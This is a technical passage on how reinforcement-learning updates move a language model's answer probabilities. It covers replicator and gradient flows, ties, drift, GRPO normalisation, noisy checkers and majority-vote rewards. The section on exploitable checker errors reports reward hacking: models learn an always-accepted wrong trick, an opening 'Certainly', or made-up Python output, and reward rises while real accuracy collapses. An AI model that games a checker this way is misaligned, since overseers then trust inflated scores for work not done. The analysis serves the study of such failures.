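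The paper proves convergence to the best alternative at a 1/n rate, but the algorithm needs the true mean score, which training can only estimate. When rewards are noisy, the step size must also be proportional to q_a, which cancels the importance weight. The proof for noisy rewards therefore does not cover the natural gradient with a constant step.

Convergence can also take a very long time. In a simulation with 20 alternatives, the best scored about 0.97 and the second best about 0.95, and noise moved each observed reward of the best alternative up or down by 3. The second best started with 88% of the probability, and the model needed about 8 million updates to shift away from it.

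### The sampled ordinary gradient

The ordinary gradient has an extra factor q_i, which cancels the division by q_i. With one draw and no baseline, the update is:

φ_a ← φ_a + η (1 − q_a) r_a

φ_j ← φ_j − η q_j r_a, for every other alternative j

The average of the sampled update is η q_i (r_i − r̄), the ordinary softmax gradient. The factor 1 − q_a shrinks the update as the drawn alternative becomes dominant, so the committal rate is exactly 1 even without a baseline.

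In the example with 1% on the exact method and η = 0.1, a streak of n shortcut draws reduces the exact method's probability to about 1/(100 + 0.18n). The sum of these probabilities over n is infinite, so the streak must end. It has about a 0.3% chance of lasting 1,000 draws, whereas under the sampled natural gradient it had an 89% chance of lasting forever.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove that this method reaches the best alternative with probability 1, even when the observed rewards are noisy. (A bandit is a problem of repeated choice among alternatives with unknown average rewards.) They assume that no two scores tie, and use the constant step size

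η = Δ_min² / (40 K^1.5 R³)

where Δ_min is the smallest gap between any two scores and R bounds the size of the rewards. A constant step usually leaves stochastic gradient methods jittering around the optimum, but here the noise fades near a vertex along with the gradient.

After n updates, the expected shortfall in score is at most C/n, with C = 80 K^1.5 R³ / (Δ_min² E[c²]). Here c is again the best alternative's lowest probability during the run, and E[c²] is the average of c² over runs. With scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and R = 1, the step size is about 0.00005. If the exact method starts at 1%, c is at most 0.01, so C is at least 400 million. The theorem guarantees an expected shortfall of at most 0.05 only after more than 8 billion updates. The bound is loose, but even the exact-gradient flow from the bad start would need about 63 million steps of this size.

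Mei, Zhong and colleagues confirmed both the convergence and the delay in simulations with ten alternatives, a step size of 0.01 and Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. When the best alternative started with a probability of 2% or 3%, that probability eventually approached 1, but only after long plateaus.

Subtracting the average reward so far made the delay worse in these simulations. After a bad start, most draws come from one inferior alternative, so the baseline is close to that alternative's score. Drawing the best alternative then raises its logit in proportion to the small gap between the two scores, whereas without a baseline the increase would be proportional to its full score. For the sampled natural gradient, a similar baseline prevents permanent failure, so whether to use a baseline depends on the update rule.

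### How large the steps can be

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the sampled ordinary gradient converges to the best alternative with probability 1 at any constant step size, again assuming no ties. Part of the proof shows that training cannot draw a single alternative forever. Suppose it did from some point on. The probabilities of all the other alternatives, added up over the run, would then have a finite sum, and the updates would change every logit by only a finite amount. But bounded logits keep every alternative's probability above some positive floor, so the sum over infinitely many draws would be infinite. This contradiction means that training must draw at least two alternatives infinitely often. The rest of the proof shows that it converges to the best alternative.

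The theorem concerns the limit and does not say how long a run takes. Lattimore bounds the regret, or shortfall in total reward, when all alternatives start equally likely. For a run of n draws, the regret grows only like a power of log n if the step size is at most

Δ² / (120 Δ_max log(nK))

where Δ_max is the gap between the best score and the worst. For the exact method, the shortcut and the guess, and a million draws, this limit is about 0.000006.

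Lattimore calls the dependence on Δ² disappointing, but it is probably unavoidable. In a continuous-time version of the algorithm, a step size that is a large enough multiple of Δ² can lead to regret proportional to nΔ, about as much as always choosing the second-best alternative. This can happen when one alternative is best, another is slightly worse, and the rest are far behind, much like the exact method, the shortcut and the guess.

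An even start avoids the long plateau when gradients are exact. When they are estimated from samples and the steps are too large, a run of lucky draws can push the shortcut well ahead early on, leaving the model where a bad start would have put it. Lattimore's proof uses a small step size to ensure that, with high probability, the logit of the best alternative never falls more than 1 below that of a worse one.

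Lattimore also reports that Baudry and colleagues found a small problem in the 2023 proof of the 1/n rate. Correcting it probably adds powers of log n to the regret bound, so the 1/n rate is best read as holding up to logarithmic factors.

### Alternatives that never come up

All these theorems allow unlimited draws, and a real run has a fixed budget. If a model draws G answers per update, an alternative with probability p is missing from all of them with probability

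(1 − p)^G

For p = 0.001 and G = 16, the chance that a group doesn't include the alternative is 0.999^16, or 98.4%. On average, the alternative appears in one group out of 63. A single group would need 693 answers for an even chance of including it, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If a prompt comes up ten times during training, with 16 answers each time, there is an 85% chance that the alternative never appears, assuming its probability stays at 0.001.

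The consequences are worst when the rare alternative is the only way to get a question right. Under GRPO, every answer in 98.4% of the groups then gets a reward of 0, so all their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. The replicator equation would raise the alternative's probability from the start, however small it was, but with finite samples a rare alternative behaves for long stretches as if its probability were zero.

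When other methods also earn reward, a rare method can lose probability before it is sampled. Suppose the exact method has probability 0.1%, the shortcut 70% and the guess 29.9%, and each answer earns its method's average score. A typical group of 16 contains eleven shortcuts and five guesses. After subtracting the group's mean, the ordinary gradient raises the shortcut's logit, lowers the guess's and leaves the exact method's unchanged. The exact method's probability falls because the softmax denominator grows, as it did with exact gradients. It still falls if an answer from the exact method replaces one of the shortcuts.

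One remedy is to draw from a different distribution than the one being trained. Chung and colleagues prove that the sampled natural gradient then converges to the best alternative with any bounded baseline, if the importance weights use the actual drawing probabilities and the smallest of these shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Mixing in uniform draws keeps the smallest probability large enough. If a tenth of the draws in the three-method example were uniform, the exact method would be missing from 57% of the groups of 16, down from 98.4%. This works with three known methods, but if the alternatives are whole answers, there are so many that a uniform draw would almost always produce nonsense.

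## Alternatives with equal scores

The replicator flow and the ordinary gradient flow end at the same vertex when a single alternative has the best score, but in different places when several alternatives tie for it. Ties are common in RLVR because the checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1, regardless of how the model found it.

Suppose a model can solve a type of problem by algebra or by drawing a diagram, and both methods always give the right answer. It can also guess, and the guess is always wrong. The scores are 1, 1 and 0. The model starts with a 40% probability of using algebra, 20% of drawing a diagram and 40% of guessing.

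### The replicator flow keeps the starting ratio

By the ratio law, the ratio of two probabilities changes at a rate set by the difference in their scores. Algebra and the diagram have equal scores, so algebra stays twice as likely as the diagram while the guess's probability shifts to them. Algebra approaches 66.7% and the diagram 33.3%. In general, the probability of each of the best alternatives approaches its starting probability divided by Q, the total starting probability of all the best alternatives.

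This limit is the KL projection of the starting point onto the best face, meaning the point on that face with the smallest KL divergence from the start. To see why, call the limit q*. Its entries are q_i(0)/Q, so for any distribution q on the face,

KL(q‖q(0)) = KL(q‖q*) − log Q

The last term is the same for every q, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when q = q*. In the example, the divergence from the starting distribution is 0.51 nats for the limiting distribution, 0.57 for an even split between the two methods, and 0.92 for algebra alone.

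Müller and colleagues describe the same limit for problems with extra linear constraints on the probabilities, and prove that the flow approaches it exponentially fast. The starting distribution therefore has a permanent effect when alternatives tie for the best score. For example, a model that starts with a uniform distribution over all the alternatives ends up dividing the probability equally among the best ones.

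### The likelier winner gains under the ordinary gradient

Under the ordinary gradient, each logit moves at the rate q_i (r_i − r̄). Algebra and the diagram have the same advantage, but algebra's logit rises twice as fast at the start because algebra is twice as likely:

d/dt log(q_i/q_j) = (q_i − q_j)(r − r̄), for two alternatives that both score r

If r is above the mean, the likelier alternative increases its lead. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two alternatives tie for the highest score, the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller strictly increases throughout training, unless the two start exactly equal. They do not determine whether this ratio levels off, so that both alternatives keep a share of the probability, or grows without limit.

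Along the exact path from the section on the ordinary gradient, the quantities x_i = exp(−φ_i) have a constant product. The losing alternatives' x_i grow without bound, so the product of the winners' x_i must go to zero. The difference between two tied winners' x_i never changes, so only the smallest of them can go to zero.

The smallest x_i belongs to the winner with the highest starting probability, and that winner's probability goes to 1. If m winners tie for the highest starting probability, each ends with probability 1/m. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO when every answer is either right or wrong. They call their dynamics replicator-style, but under the replicator equation itself, the probabilities of the correct answers would keep their starting ratios.

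In the example, the x_i start at 2.5 for algebra, 5 for the diagram and 2.5 for the guess, if each logit starts at log q_i. Let D = 2.5 be the fixed difference between the first two and P = 31.25 the fixed product of all three. Late in training x_1 is small, the diagram's x_2 is close to D, and the guess's x_3 is close to P/(D x_1). The probabilities are then roughly

q_2 ≈ x_1/D for the diagram, and q_3 ≈ D x_1²/P for the guess

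Since algebra's advantage equals q_3, x_1 shrinks at the rate q_3 x_1, or about D x_1³/P. The solution is x_1² ≈ P/(2Dt), which gives

q_3 ≈ 1/(2t) and q_2 ≈ √(P/(2D³t)) = 1/√t

The exact values approach these formulas:

| t | Algebra | Diagram | Guess | Algebra ÷ diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| 10 | 72.7% | 20.0% | 7.3% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 8.9% | 0.6% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.05% | 32 |
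| 10,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.005% | 100 |

The diagram's probability rises at first, peaking at 22.6% near t = 3, because both methods gain probability from the guess. The diagram then loses probability to algebra, although the two are equally good and the expected score barely changes. The model is right 99.4% of the time by t = 100, but the diagram's probability keeps falling, from 8.9% at t = 100 to 1.0% at t = 10,000.

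Under the ordinary gradient, one winner takes over completely because the guess's share shrinks slowly. The guess keeps driving the two winners apart even when it has almost disappeared. The log-ratio of the winners grows at the rate (q_1 − q_2) q_3, which is about 1/(2t) late in training. Added up over time, this gives ½ log t, which has no upper limit. If the guess's share fell exponentially, as it does under the replicator equation, the total would be finite and the diagram would keep some of its probability.

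The takeover can be very slow if the winners start close together. If they start at 40% and 20%, the diagram falls to 10% at about t = 75. If they start at 31% and 29%, with the guess still at 40%, the diagram doesn't fall to 10% until about t = 91,000. A training run of ordinary length could leave such a pair almost unchanged.

Tied alternatives with below-average scores become more equal in probability instead. Their advantage is negative, so the more likely one loses probability faster. The difference between their x_i also stays fixed, but both x_i grow without bound, so the ratio of their probabilities tends to 1. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern in GRPO, where probability concentrates on one correct answer while the probabilities of the wrong answers become more equal as they approach zero.

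### The effect of GRPO's normalisation

GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. With exact expectations, this scales every logit's rate of change by the same factor, so the probabilities follow the same path at a different speed. As the guess becomes rare, the standard deviation shrinks, so dividing by it speeds up training. The rates that Rad and colleagues derive imply that the guess's share then falls like 1/t² and the diagram's like 1/t.

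At any given error rate, however, the diagram has the same share under both methods, about √(2q_3) in the example. At an error rate of 0.05%, that share is about 3%. The normalisation therefore makes the model lose diversity sooner, but at the same level of accuracy.

Without the normalisation, the less likely winners also lose probability faster when there are more wrong answers. By the same analysis, their probabilities fall as t^(−M/(M+1)) for M wrong answers, which is the 1/√t of the example when M = 1 and close to 1/t when M is large.

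### When tied policies differ outside training

Which of the equally rewarded policies survives doesn't affect the training reward, but it can greatly affect behaviour outside training. Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model as a mixture of three policies. One answered questions labelled 2024 and refused later ones (80% of the fine-tuning data), another answered questions up to 2025 (15%), and the third answered questions up to 2026 (5%). They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025.

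On those questions, the last two policies score equally or nearly so, and the first scores lower. The replicator equation would keep the ratio of the last two policies' probabilities at 3 to 1, bringing the 2026 policy to a probability of 25%. The ordinary gradient would raise it to about 9% and then let it fall towards zero. In the experiment, the model improved on 2025 questions but still underperformed on 2026 ones. A further round of training on 2026 questions improved performance on those, but not on questions labelled 2027.

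Both flows leave the 2026 policy in the minority, so this outcome does not distinguish between them. The policy's share at the end of the first round would distinguish them, since one flow predicts 25% and the other less than 9%. The second round's success suggests that the policy had not become too rare to sample.

### Random drift

So far the expectations have been exact. Sampling adds random changes, and between tied alternatives there is no difference in score to counteract them.

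Cross's learning rule shows the effect most simply. Suppose only algebra and the diagram remain, both always earn 1, and the learner picks algebra with probability q. When it picks algebra, q rises by α(1 − q). Otherwise q falls by αq. The average change is zero, as in the replicator equation, but each learner's q keeps moving until it settles at 0 or 1. Because the average stays constant, if many learners start at q = 2/3, about two thirds of them end up using only algebra and the rest use only the diagram.

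Biologists call this genetic drift. The quantity q(1 − q) measures how mixed the learner is, and each update multiplies its average by 1 − α². With α = 0.1 the average halves about every 69 updates, and with α = 0.01 about every 6,900. One unit of replicator time contains only 1/α updates, so the drift over any fixed stretch of that time vanishes as α goes to zero. The drift is therefore consistent with the theorem that Cross's rule converges to the replicator dynamics.

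The sampled ordinary gradient without a baseline drifts differently. If algebra has a probability of 60% and the diagram 40%, drawing algebra raises its log-odds by 0.8η and drawing the diagram lowers them by 1.2η. Algebra is drawn more often but shifts the log-odds less each time, so the average change is 0.6 × 0.8η − 0.4 × 1.2η = 0. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk with bounded steps. The walk cannot settle at any finite value and swings without limit in both directions. The model can spend a very long time using almost only algebra, but it eventually returns to the diagram.

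When every answer in a group earns the same reward, subtracting the group's mean reward makes all the advantages zero, so the probabilities don't drift. Ahmadi and colleagues list this among the limitations of their experiments, because such groups provide little or no signal. Drift between correct answers therefore requires either a wrong answer in the group or an update without a baseline.

When the guess is down to 1%, only 15% of groups of 16 answers contain a guess, and at 0.1% only 1.6% do, so the random changes become rare as the model improves. But while wrong answers are still common, the random changes can break a perfect tie between two correct methods. Suppose algebra and the diagram each have 30% and the guess has 40%. The exact gradient would keep the two methods level forever, but in a group of 16 their counts typically differ by about three. The update favors the method that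 happens to come up more often, and the ordinary gradient then tends to widen its lead.

Rad and colleagues model this randomness as genetic drift added to the average motion. The drift's typical size is proportional to η/√G for groups of G answers, so making the groups four times as large halves it. Larger groups make it less likely that the winner is decided by chance, but the alternative more likely to win still tends to gain probability.

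### Collapse when every reward is equal

Sinha and colleagues go further, saying that their argument for collapse "does not depend on rewards being unequal", because the likelier outcome still receives a larger update. Their theorem contradicts this if all the outcomes tie. Under the theorem, the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j, where p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage. If every reward is equal, every advantage is zero, and so is the rate. The expected reward is then the same for all policies, so its gradient is zero everywhere.

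The claim holds for outcomes that have equal scores and beat some alternative the model still produces. The extra factor of probability then favours the likelier outcome, as in the example. For outcomes with equal scores below the mean, the same factor makes their probabilities more equal.

Most of the paper's experiments fall under the case where some alternatives score lower. In one, a policy moves through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions and much lower rewards elsewhere. After GRPO training, the policy put most of its probability on one of the four, even with an entropy bonus. In another, a language model proposed hypotheses and received a reward of 1 for each valid one. After GRPO training, its samples recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid three-dimensional structures and 9.5% of the valid Boolean expressions. These rates do not show how much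 of the concentration came from training and how much was already in the pretrained model, but a variant that corrects for outcome frequency recovered far more with the same sampling budget.

In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested equal rewards on a grid with two goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both goals early in training, but later nearly all its walks went to the goal with more paths. If every path were equally likely at the start, that goal would begin with a 5 to 1 lead, and any walks that reached neither goal would supply the lower rewards needed to widen it. If every walk in a group reached a goal, subtracting the mean would leave no reward signal. The result is good evidence that training can collapse onto one of two equally rewarded outcomes in practice, but it cannot show that equal rewards alone are enough to cause this, because the theorem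 rules that out.

### Trajectory locking

Ahmadi and colleagues make a related argument about diffusion language models, in which many sequences of rounds, or paths, can lead to the same finished text. They call the concentration of probability on a few paths trajectory locking. Their argument has four steps:

1. The reward depends only on the finished text, so all paths to the same text tie.
2. Training directly reinforces only the paths it samples. A path that comes up slightly more often early on gets more positive updates, and then comes up more often still.
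3. The paths therefore behave as if they had unequal scores, which the paper calls effective scores.
4. Under the replicator equation, unequal scores concentrate probability exponentially on the highest-scoring paths.

The first step is exact and the last is the ratio law, so the argument depends mainly on the steps between them. With the true scores, the replicator equation never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two paths to the same text, so all the inequality the argument needs comes from step 3. The paper names possible sources of this inequality, such as uneven sampling and the approximations used in place of exact likelihoods, but it treats the effective scores as given.

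A fixed score is a poor model of uneven sampling. As in the calculation with 60% and 40%, when all paths tie and the update has no baseline, the likelier path gets more updates, but the average change in the log-odds is still zero. Chance may raise one path's log-odds for a while and then the other's, whereas a path with a higher fixed score gains log-odds at a constant rate.

When some texts fail, the ordinary gradient does create a systematic difference between paths with equal scores. The effective score of a path is then q_i (r − r̄), the rate at which its logit moves. In the example with algebra and the diagram, which also have equal scores, the gap between the effective scores is 0.08 at the start, 0.038 at t = 10 and 0.005 at t = 100. Treating the effective scores as constant correctly predicts that the difference favors algebra, but greatly overestimates how quickly it grows. A constant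 gap of 0.08 would make algebra about 6,000 times as likely as the diagram by t = 100, when it is actually 10 times as likely.

The ordinary gradient supports Ahmadi and colleagues' conclusion better than the replicator equation does, because it concentrates probability on the more likely of two paths even when their scores are equal, provided the text they lead to scores above the mean.

The paper describes the analysis with effective scores as "an auxiliary lens on trajectory concentration" and presents locking as a mechanism that may reduce coverage in practice. It does not claim that exact policy-gradient updates must always collapse.

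They also connect locking to the variety of answers. Each path leads to one answer, so a model cannot produce more distinct answers than it has paths, and the entropy of its answers cannot exceed the entropy of its paths. Both statements are true, but they only set upper limits. Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, each by eight equally likely paths. If every answer locks onto a single path, the entropy of the paths falls from log 32 to log 4, but the four answers remain equally likely. Moving probability among the paths to one answer cannot change how often the model gives that answer, so the model loses answers only if probability also moves between them.

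Ahmadi and colleagues report locking as a recurring failure of existing methods, and compare their own method with two of them, ESPO and JustGRPO. They describe ESPO as treating the whole text as a single action and scoring it with a bound on its likelihood, so its update does not single out the path that produced the text. JustGRPO trains the model to write from left to right, which leaves each text only one order of writing during training. If these methods lose correct answers under repeated sampling, competition between the correct texts explains the loss more directly than competition between the paths to each text.

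## Scores that change during training

The exponential solution needs scores that stay fixed while the probabilities move. In language-model training they often don't. GRPO rescales its rewards by a number that depends on how often the model is right, checkers make mistakes, and some methods reward an answer for being common. One can still write all of these as replicator equations if the scores may depend on the current probabilities:

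dq_i/dt = q_i (f_i(q) − f̄(q)), where f̄(q) = sum over j of q_j f_j(q)

This is less of an achievement than it looks, because the same is true of almost any way of moving probability around.

### Every smooth flow fits the form

Raju and Krishnaprasad (2020), in *Lie algebra structure of fitness and replicator control*, prove that every smooth flow that stays on the simplex is a replicator flow in the interior, and they credit Stephen Smale with a similar earlier result. To prove this, let the flow be dq_i/dt = Φ_i(q). The Φ_i sum to zero because the total probability stays at 1. Let the scores be f_i = Φ_i/q_i. Their mean f̄ is the sum of the Φ_j, which is zero, so q_i (f_i − f̄) = Φ_i.

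In the arithmetic example, the projection dynamic moves the three probabilities at rates of 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Dividing each rate by the corresponding probability (20%, 50% and 30%) gives scores of 1.5, 0 and −1, and with these scores the projection dynamic is a replicator flow. When the rough estimate's probability has fallen to 1%, its score is −30. The scores are unbounded near an edge, which lets the projection dynamic bring a probability to zero in finite time.

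An equation can have the replicator form without concentrating probability. Raju and Krishnaprasad apply their theorem to a molecule that switches at random between shapes. With two shapes and equal switching rates k, the first shape's probability q_1 changes at the rate k (q_2 − q_1), so its score is k (q_2/q_1 − 1). When q_1 is 10%, the score is 8k because the shape is rare, and the molecule ends up spending half its time in each shape.

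The statement that training follows a replicator equation yields no predictions without an assumption about the scores. For example, under the ordinary softmax gradient, the logits move at the rates q_i (r_i − r̄), and taking these rates as the scores f_i puts the cubic flow in replicator form. The alternative with the highest reward can still lose probability under this flow, because its score f_i can be below the mean score.

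When scores change during training, part of the ratio law still holds. At each moment log(q_i/q_j) changes at the rate f_i − f_j, so its total change over a run is the integral of f_i − f_j over time. The variance law for the mean score fails, because in the construction used for the proof the mean score is zero at every moment, however much the scores vary. Adding the same function of q to every score can change the mean by any amount without affecting the flow, so a rising mean score is informative only when the scores have a meaning of their own, as rewards do.

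### Dividing by the standard deviation

To see what GRPO's division does to the scores, suppose the checker is perfect, and sort the answers to one question into right and wrong, with p for the share of wrong ones. The mean reward is 1 − p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). With exact expectations, a right answer has the advantage p/√(p(1 − p)) and a wrong one −(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). The two differ by

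1/√(p(1 − p))

Without the division they would differ by 1. The gap between right and wrong therefore widens as either kind of answer becomes rare.

To get the motion of p, let a single logit z set the wrong share, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A wrong answer comes up with probability p and moves z by its advantage times 1 − p. A right answer comes up with probability 1 − p and moves z by its advantage times −p. On average,

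dz/dt = −η p(1 − p) × 1/√(p(1 − p)) = −η √(p(1 − p))

Since dp/dt = p(1 − p) dz/dt, this gives the equation that Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO with a perfect checker:

dp/dt = −η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

The equation has an exact solution. The sum of the two advantages, √(p/(1 − p)) − √((1 − p)/p), falls at the constant rate η/2. Late in training, p is small and this sum is close to −1/√p, so p ≈ 4/(η²t²).

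The table compares three rules on a question the model initially answers correctly half the time, with η = 1. Under each rule, dp/dt is −p(1 − p) times the entry in the second column, so the rules differ only in the score gap.

| Rule | Score gap between right and wrong | Time to 99% right | Time to 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Ordinary gradient | p(1 − p) | 108 | 1,013 |
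| GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | 20 | 63 |

With separate logits for right and wrong answers, as in the earlier sections, the last two rules run twice as fast. The equations are symmetric, so the same times apply to going from 1% or 0.1% right to an even split. GRPO's division recovers much of the speed that the ordinary gradient loses when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, but it is still much slower than the replicator equation.

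GRPO moves p fastest when the model is right half the time. At an accuracy of 10% or 90%, p changes less than a quarter as fast. Rad and colleagues point out that this fits earlier findings that questions of medium difficulty are the most useful for training.

The 1/t² tail requires large groups, however. In a group of eight answers, a single mistake has an advantage of −√7, or about −2.6, which is the most negative value possible. Under the exact formula, its magnitude would grow without limit as mistakes become rare. With groups of G answers, once p is well below 1/G, most groups contain no mistake and provide no learning signal, and the probability that a group contains one mistake is about Gp. Averaging over groups then gives dp/dt ≈ −η√(G − 1) p², so p again falls like 1/t. In practice, the division speeds up the late stage by a constant factor of about √(G − 1).

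### Checkers that make mistakes

A checker for mathematics may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and unit tests may pass a faulty program. Rad and colleagues describe a checker by two numbers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance that it accepts a right answer, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. These are now the average rewards of right and wrong answers, so the score gap before normalisation is

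J = TPR − FPR

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. The mean reward is m = TPR − Jp and the standard deviation is σ = √(m(1 − m)). A right answer has the advantage Jp/σ and a wrong one −J(1 − p)/σ, and the same steps as before give

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

Everything on the right except J is positive. If J is positive, the wrong share falls towards zero. If J is negative, it grows towards 1, and if J is zero, it has no tendency to move. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate": noise with a positive J slows training down but leaves the endpoint where it was. (A KL penalty changes this, because the endpoint then depends on J too.)

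They also suggest that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, which would be right without the division by σ. With the division, the slowdown depends on the kind of error and on how far training has come. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, σ no longer vanishes as p goes to zero, and the tail changes from 1/t² to 1/t. With a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones (J = 0.7), a model that starts from an even split takes 2.6 times as long to get down to 1% wrong answers as it would with a perfect checker, and seven times as long to get down to 0.1%.

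Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with three billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on 10,239 problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty, for two passes through the data (1,410 steps). Unit tests marked each answer, and the researchers then flipped some marks at random, at preset error rates. They ran each setting five times and measured how often the model's first answer was right on 594 held-out problems. This rate started at about 12.8%.

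The last column of the table is a rough check on the equation. It treats the whole set as one question that starts at 12.8%, with η chosen so that the noise-free run ends at the measured 20.8%.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Measured accuracy | One-question equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 20.8% (fitted) |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 16.3% |
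| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | 12.4% |

The sign of J correctly predicts which runs improve. The equation also gets the two runs with J = 0.3 about right, including their order. Rad and colleagues take that order as support for their result about the tails, but by that result the run without false rejections should have the faster tail, and it did worse. At these accuracies, neither run is near its tail. The difference comes from σ at the start, which is 0.19 when the checker rejects most right answers and 0.44 when it accepts most wrong ones. GRPO divides by σ, so the run with the smaller σ moves more than twice as fast.

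The equation's prediction is badly wrong for the run with J = −0.1. It predicts that such a slightly misleading checker would lower accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but the model lost nearly all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that longer answers may have run into the length limit, which earns a reward of zero and pushes J further down. But under the equation, even a checker that always accepted wrong answers and always rejected right ones would have lowered accuracy only to about 8% in the same time. The collapse must therefore have a cause that the single-question equation leaves out.

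False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections in other experiments. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks and three seeds, was 48.4% with a clean checker. J was 0.9 in both noisy cases, but accuracy was 47.8% when the checker rejected 10% of right answers and 46.8% when it accepted 10% of wrong ones.

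The rule about J has held up less well across models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 76% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. J is 0.4 at 30%, so the equation predicts slower learning but no collapse. In another study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500 from entirely random rewards, where J is zero and the equation predicts no change. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some earlier findings of robustness came mainly from correct labels left in the supposedly wrong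 data.

### Errors the model can exploit

The derivation with J assumes that the checker accepts every wrong answer with the same probability. Real checkers accept some wrong answers more often than others, so wrong answers have different scores.

Suppose the first alternative in the earlier example, with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, is a trick whose answers are always wrong and always accepted, rather than an exact method. The shortcut is still right 90% of the time and the guess 10%, and the checker judges their answers correctly. The starting probabilities are again 1%, 5% and 94%. The checker initially accepts only 1.2% of wrong answers, so J is 0.99.

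The replicator flow is the same as before, since it depends only on the scores. The model's true accuracy rises from 14% to about 62% near t = 7, as the shortcut replaces the guess. Then the trick becomes dominant, and true accuracy drops to 18% by t = 30 and below 1% by t = 62, while the mean reward climbs to 0.999. Measured before training, J would have made the checker look almost perfect. J stays positive throughout training but shrinks towards zero, because the wrong answers that remain are increasingly the ones the checker accepts.

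Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced outcomes like this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors at moderate rates only delayed learning. A fault that rejected right answers written in a common mathematical format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format.

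False acceptances had a different effect, which depended on the word that triggered them. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum properly, but Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for the clean checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program and make up its output, and they report an accuracy of 0.6%.

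The stall happens because once every answer contains "Certainly", every answer earns 1, so all the advantages are zero and getting the sum right no longer earns extra reward. The "python" collapse is closer to the trick above, since the behaviour that earned the reward interfered with doing the sum. A word that worked only half the time didn't catch on because its average reward was too low to compete with actually doing the sum.

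Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. A replicator equation with a separate score for each wrong alternative would predict the same.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Some methods do without a checker. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) samples a group of answers to a question and rewards those that match the group's most common answer. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse this and a smoother relative, in which an answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it. That chance is the answer's own probability, so f_i = q_i and

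dq_i/dt = q_i (q_i − S), where S = sum over j of q_j²

Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and a second wrong answer 25% of the time. S is 0.345. Initially, the first wrong answer's share grows by 0.022 per unit of time, the right answer's share grows by 0.002, and the second wrong answer's share shrinks by 0.024. S soon exceeds the right answer's share, which then starts to fall, and the first wrong answer ends up with all the probability.

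The answer that starts with the highest probability always wins under this flow, because log(q_i/q_j) changes at the rate q_i − q_j, so every lead grows. Under the ordinary gradient, the rate is (q_i − q_j)(q_i + q_j − S). S never exceeds the leading answer's probability, so its lead over every other answer still grows. Neither flow depends on whether the leading answer is correct.

The mean reward S rises at a rate equal to twice the variance of the scores. If the scores were fixed, the rate would equal the variance. The extra increase comes from changes in the scores, since an answer's score rises as the answer becomes more popular. S rises even when the model is learning to get a question wrong, so the reward alone can look like steady progress.

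### How much smoothing prevents collapse

Pulling the model towards the uniform distribution over the n possible answers can keep the leading answer from taking all the probability. Under the natural gradient, the term that Hwang and Hwang study adds c (1/n − q_i) to the rate of change of each probability q_i, much like the mutation term in biological versions of the replicator equation. They find two thresholds for the strength c when there are three or more answers.

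The lower threshold is c = 1/n, below which the uniform distribution is unstable. If answer i has probability 1/n + δ, with δ small, agreement makes δ grow at the relative rate 1/n and smoothing shrinks it at the relative rate c. When c is above 1/n, δ shrinks overall and the uniform distribution is stable.

For the upper threshold, suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the leader's rate to zero and simplifying gives

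c = (n/(n − 1)) M(1 − M)

The right-hand side is largest at M = 1/2, where it equals n/(4(n − 1)). If the smoothing is stronger than this value, every starting distribution ends at the uniform distribution. If it is below 1/n, almost every starting distribution ends with its initial leader as the most probable answer.

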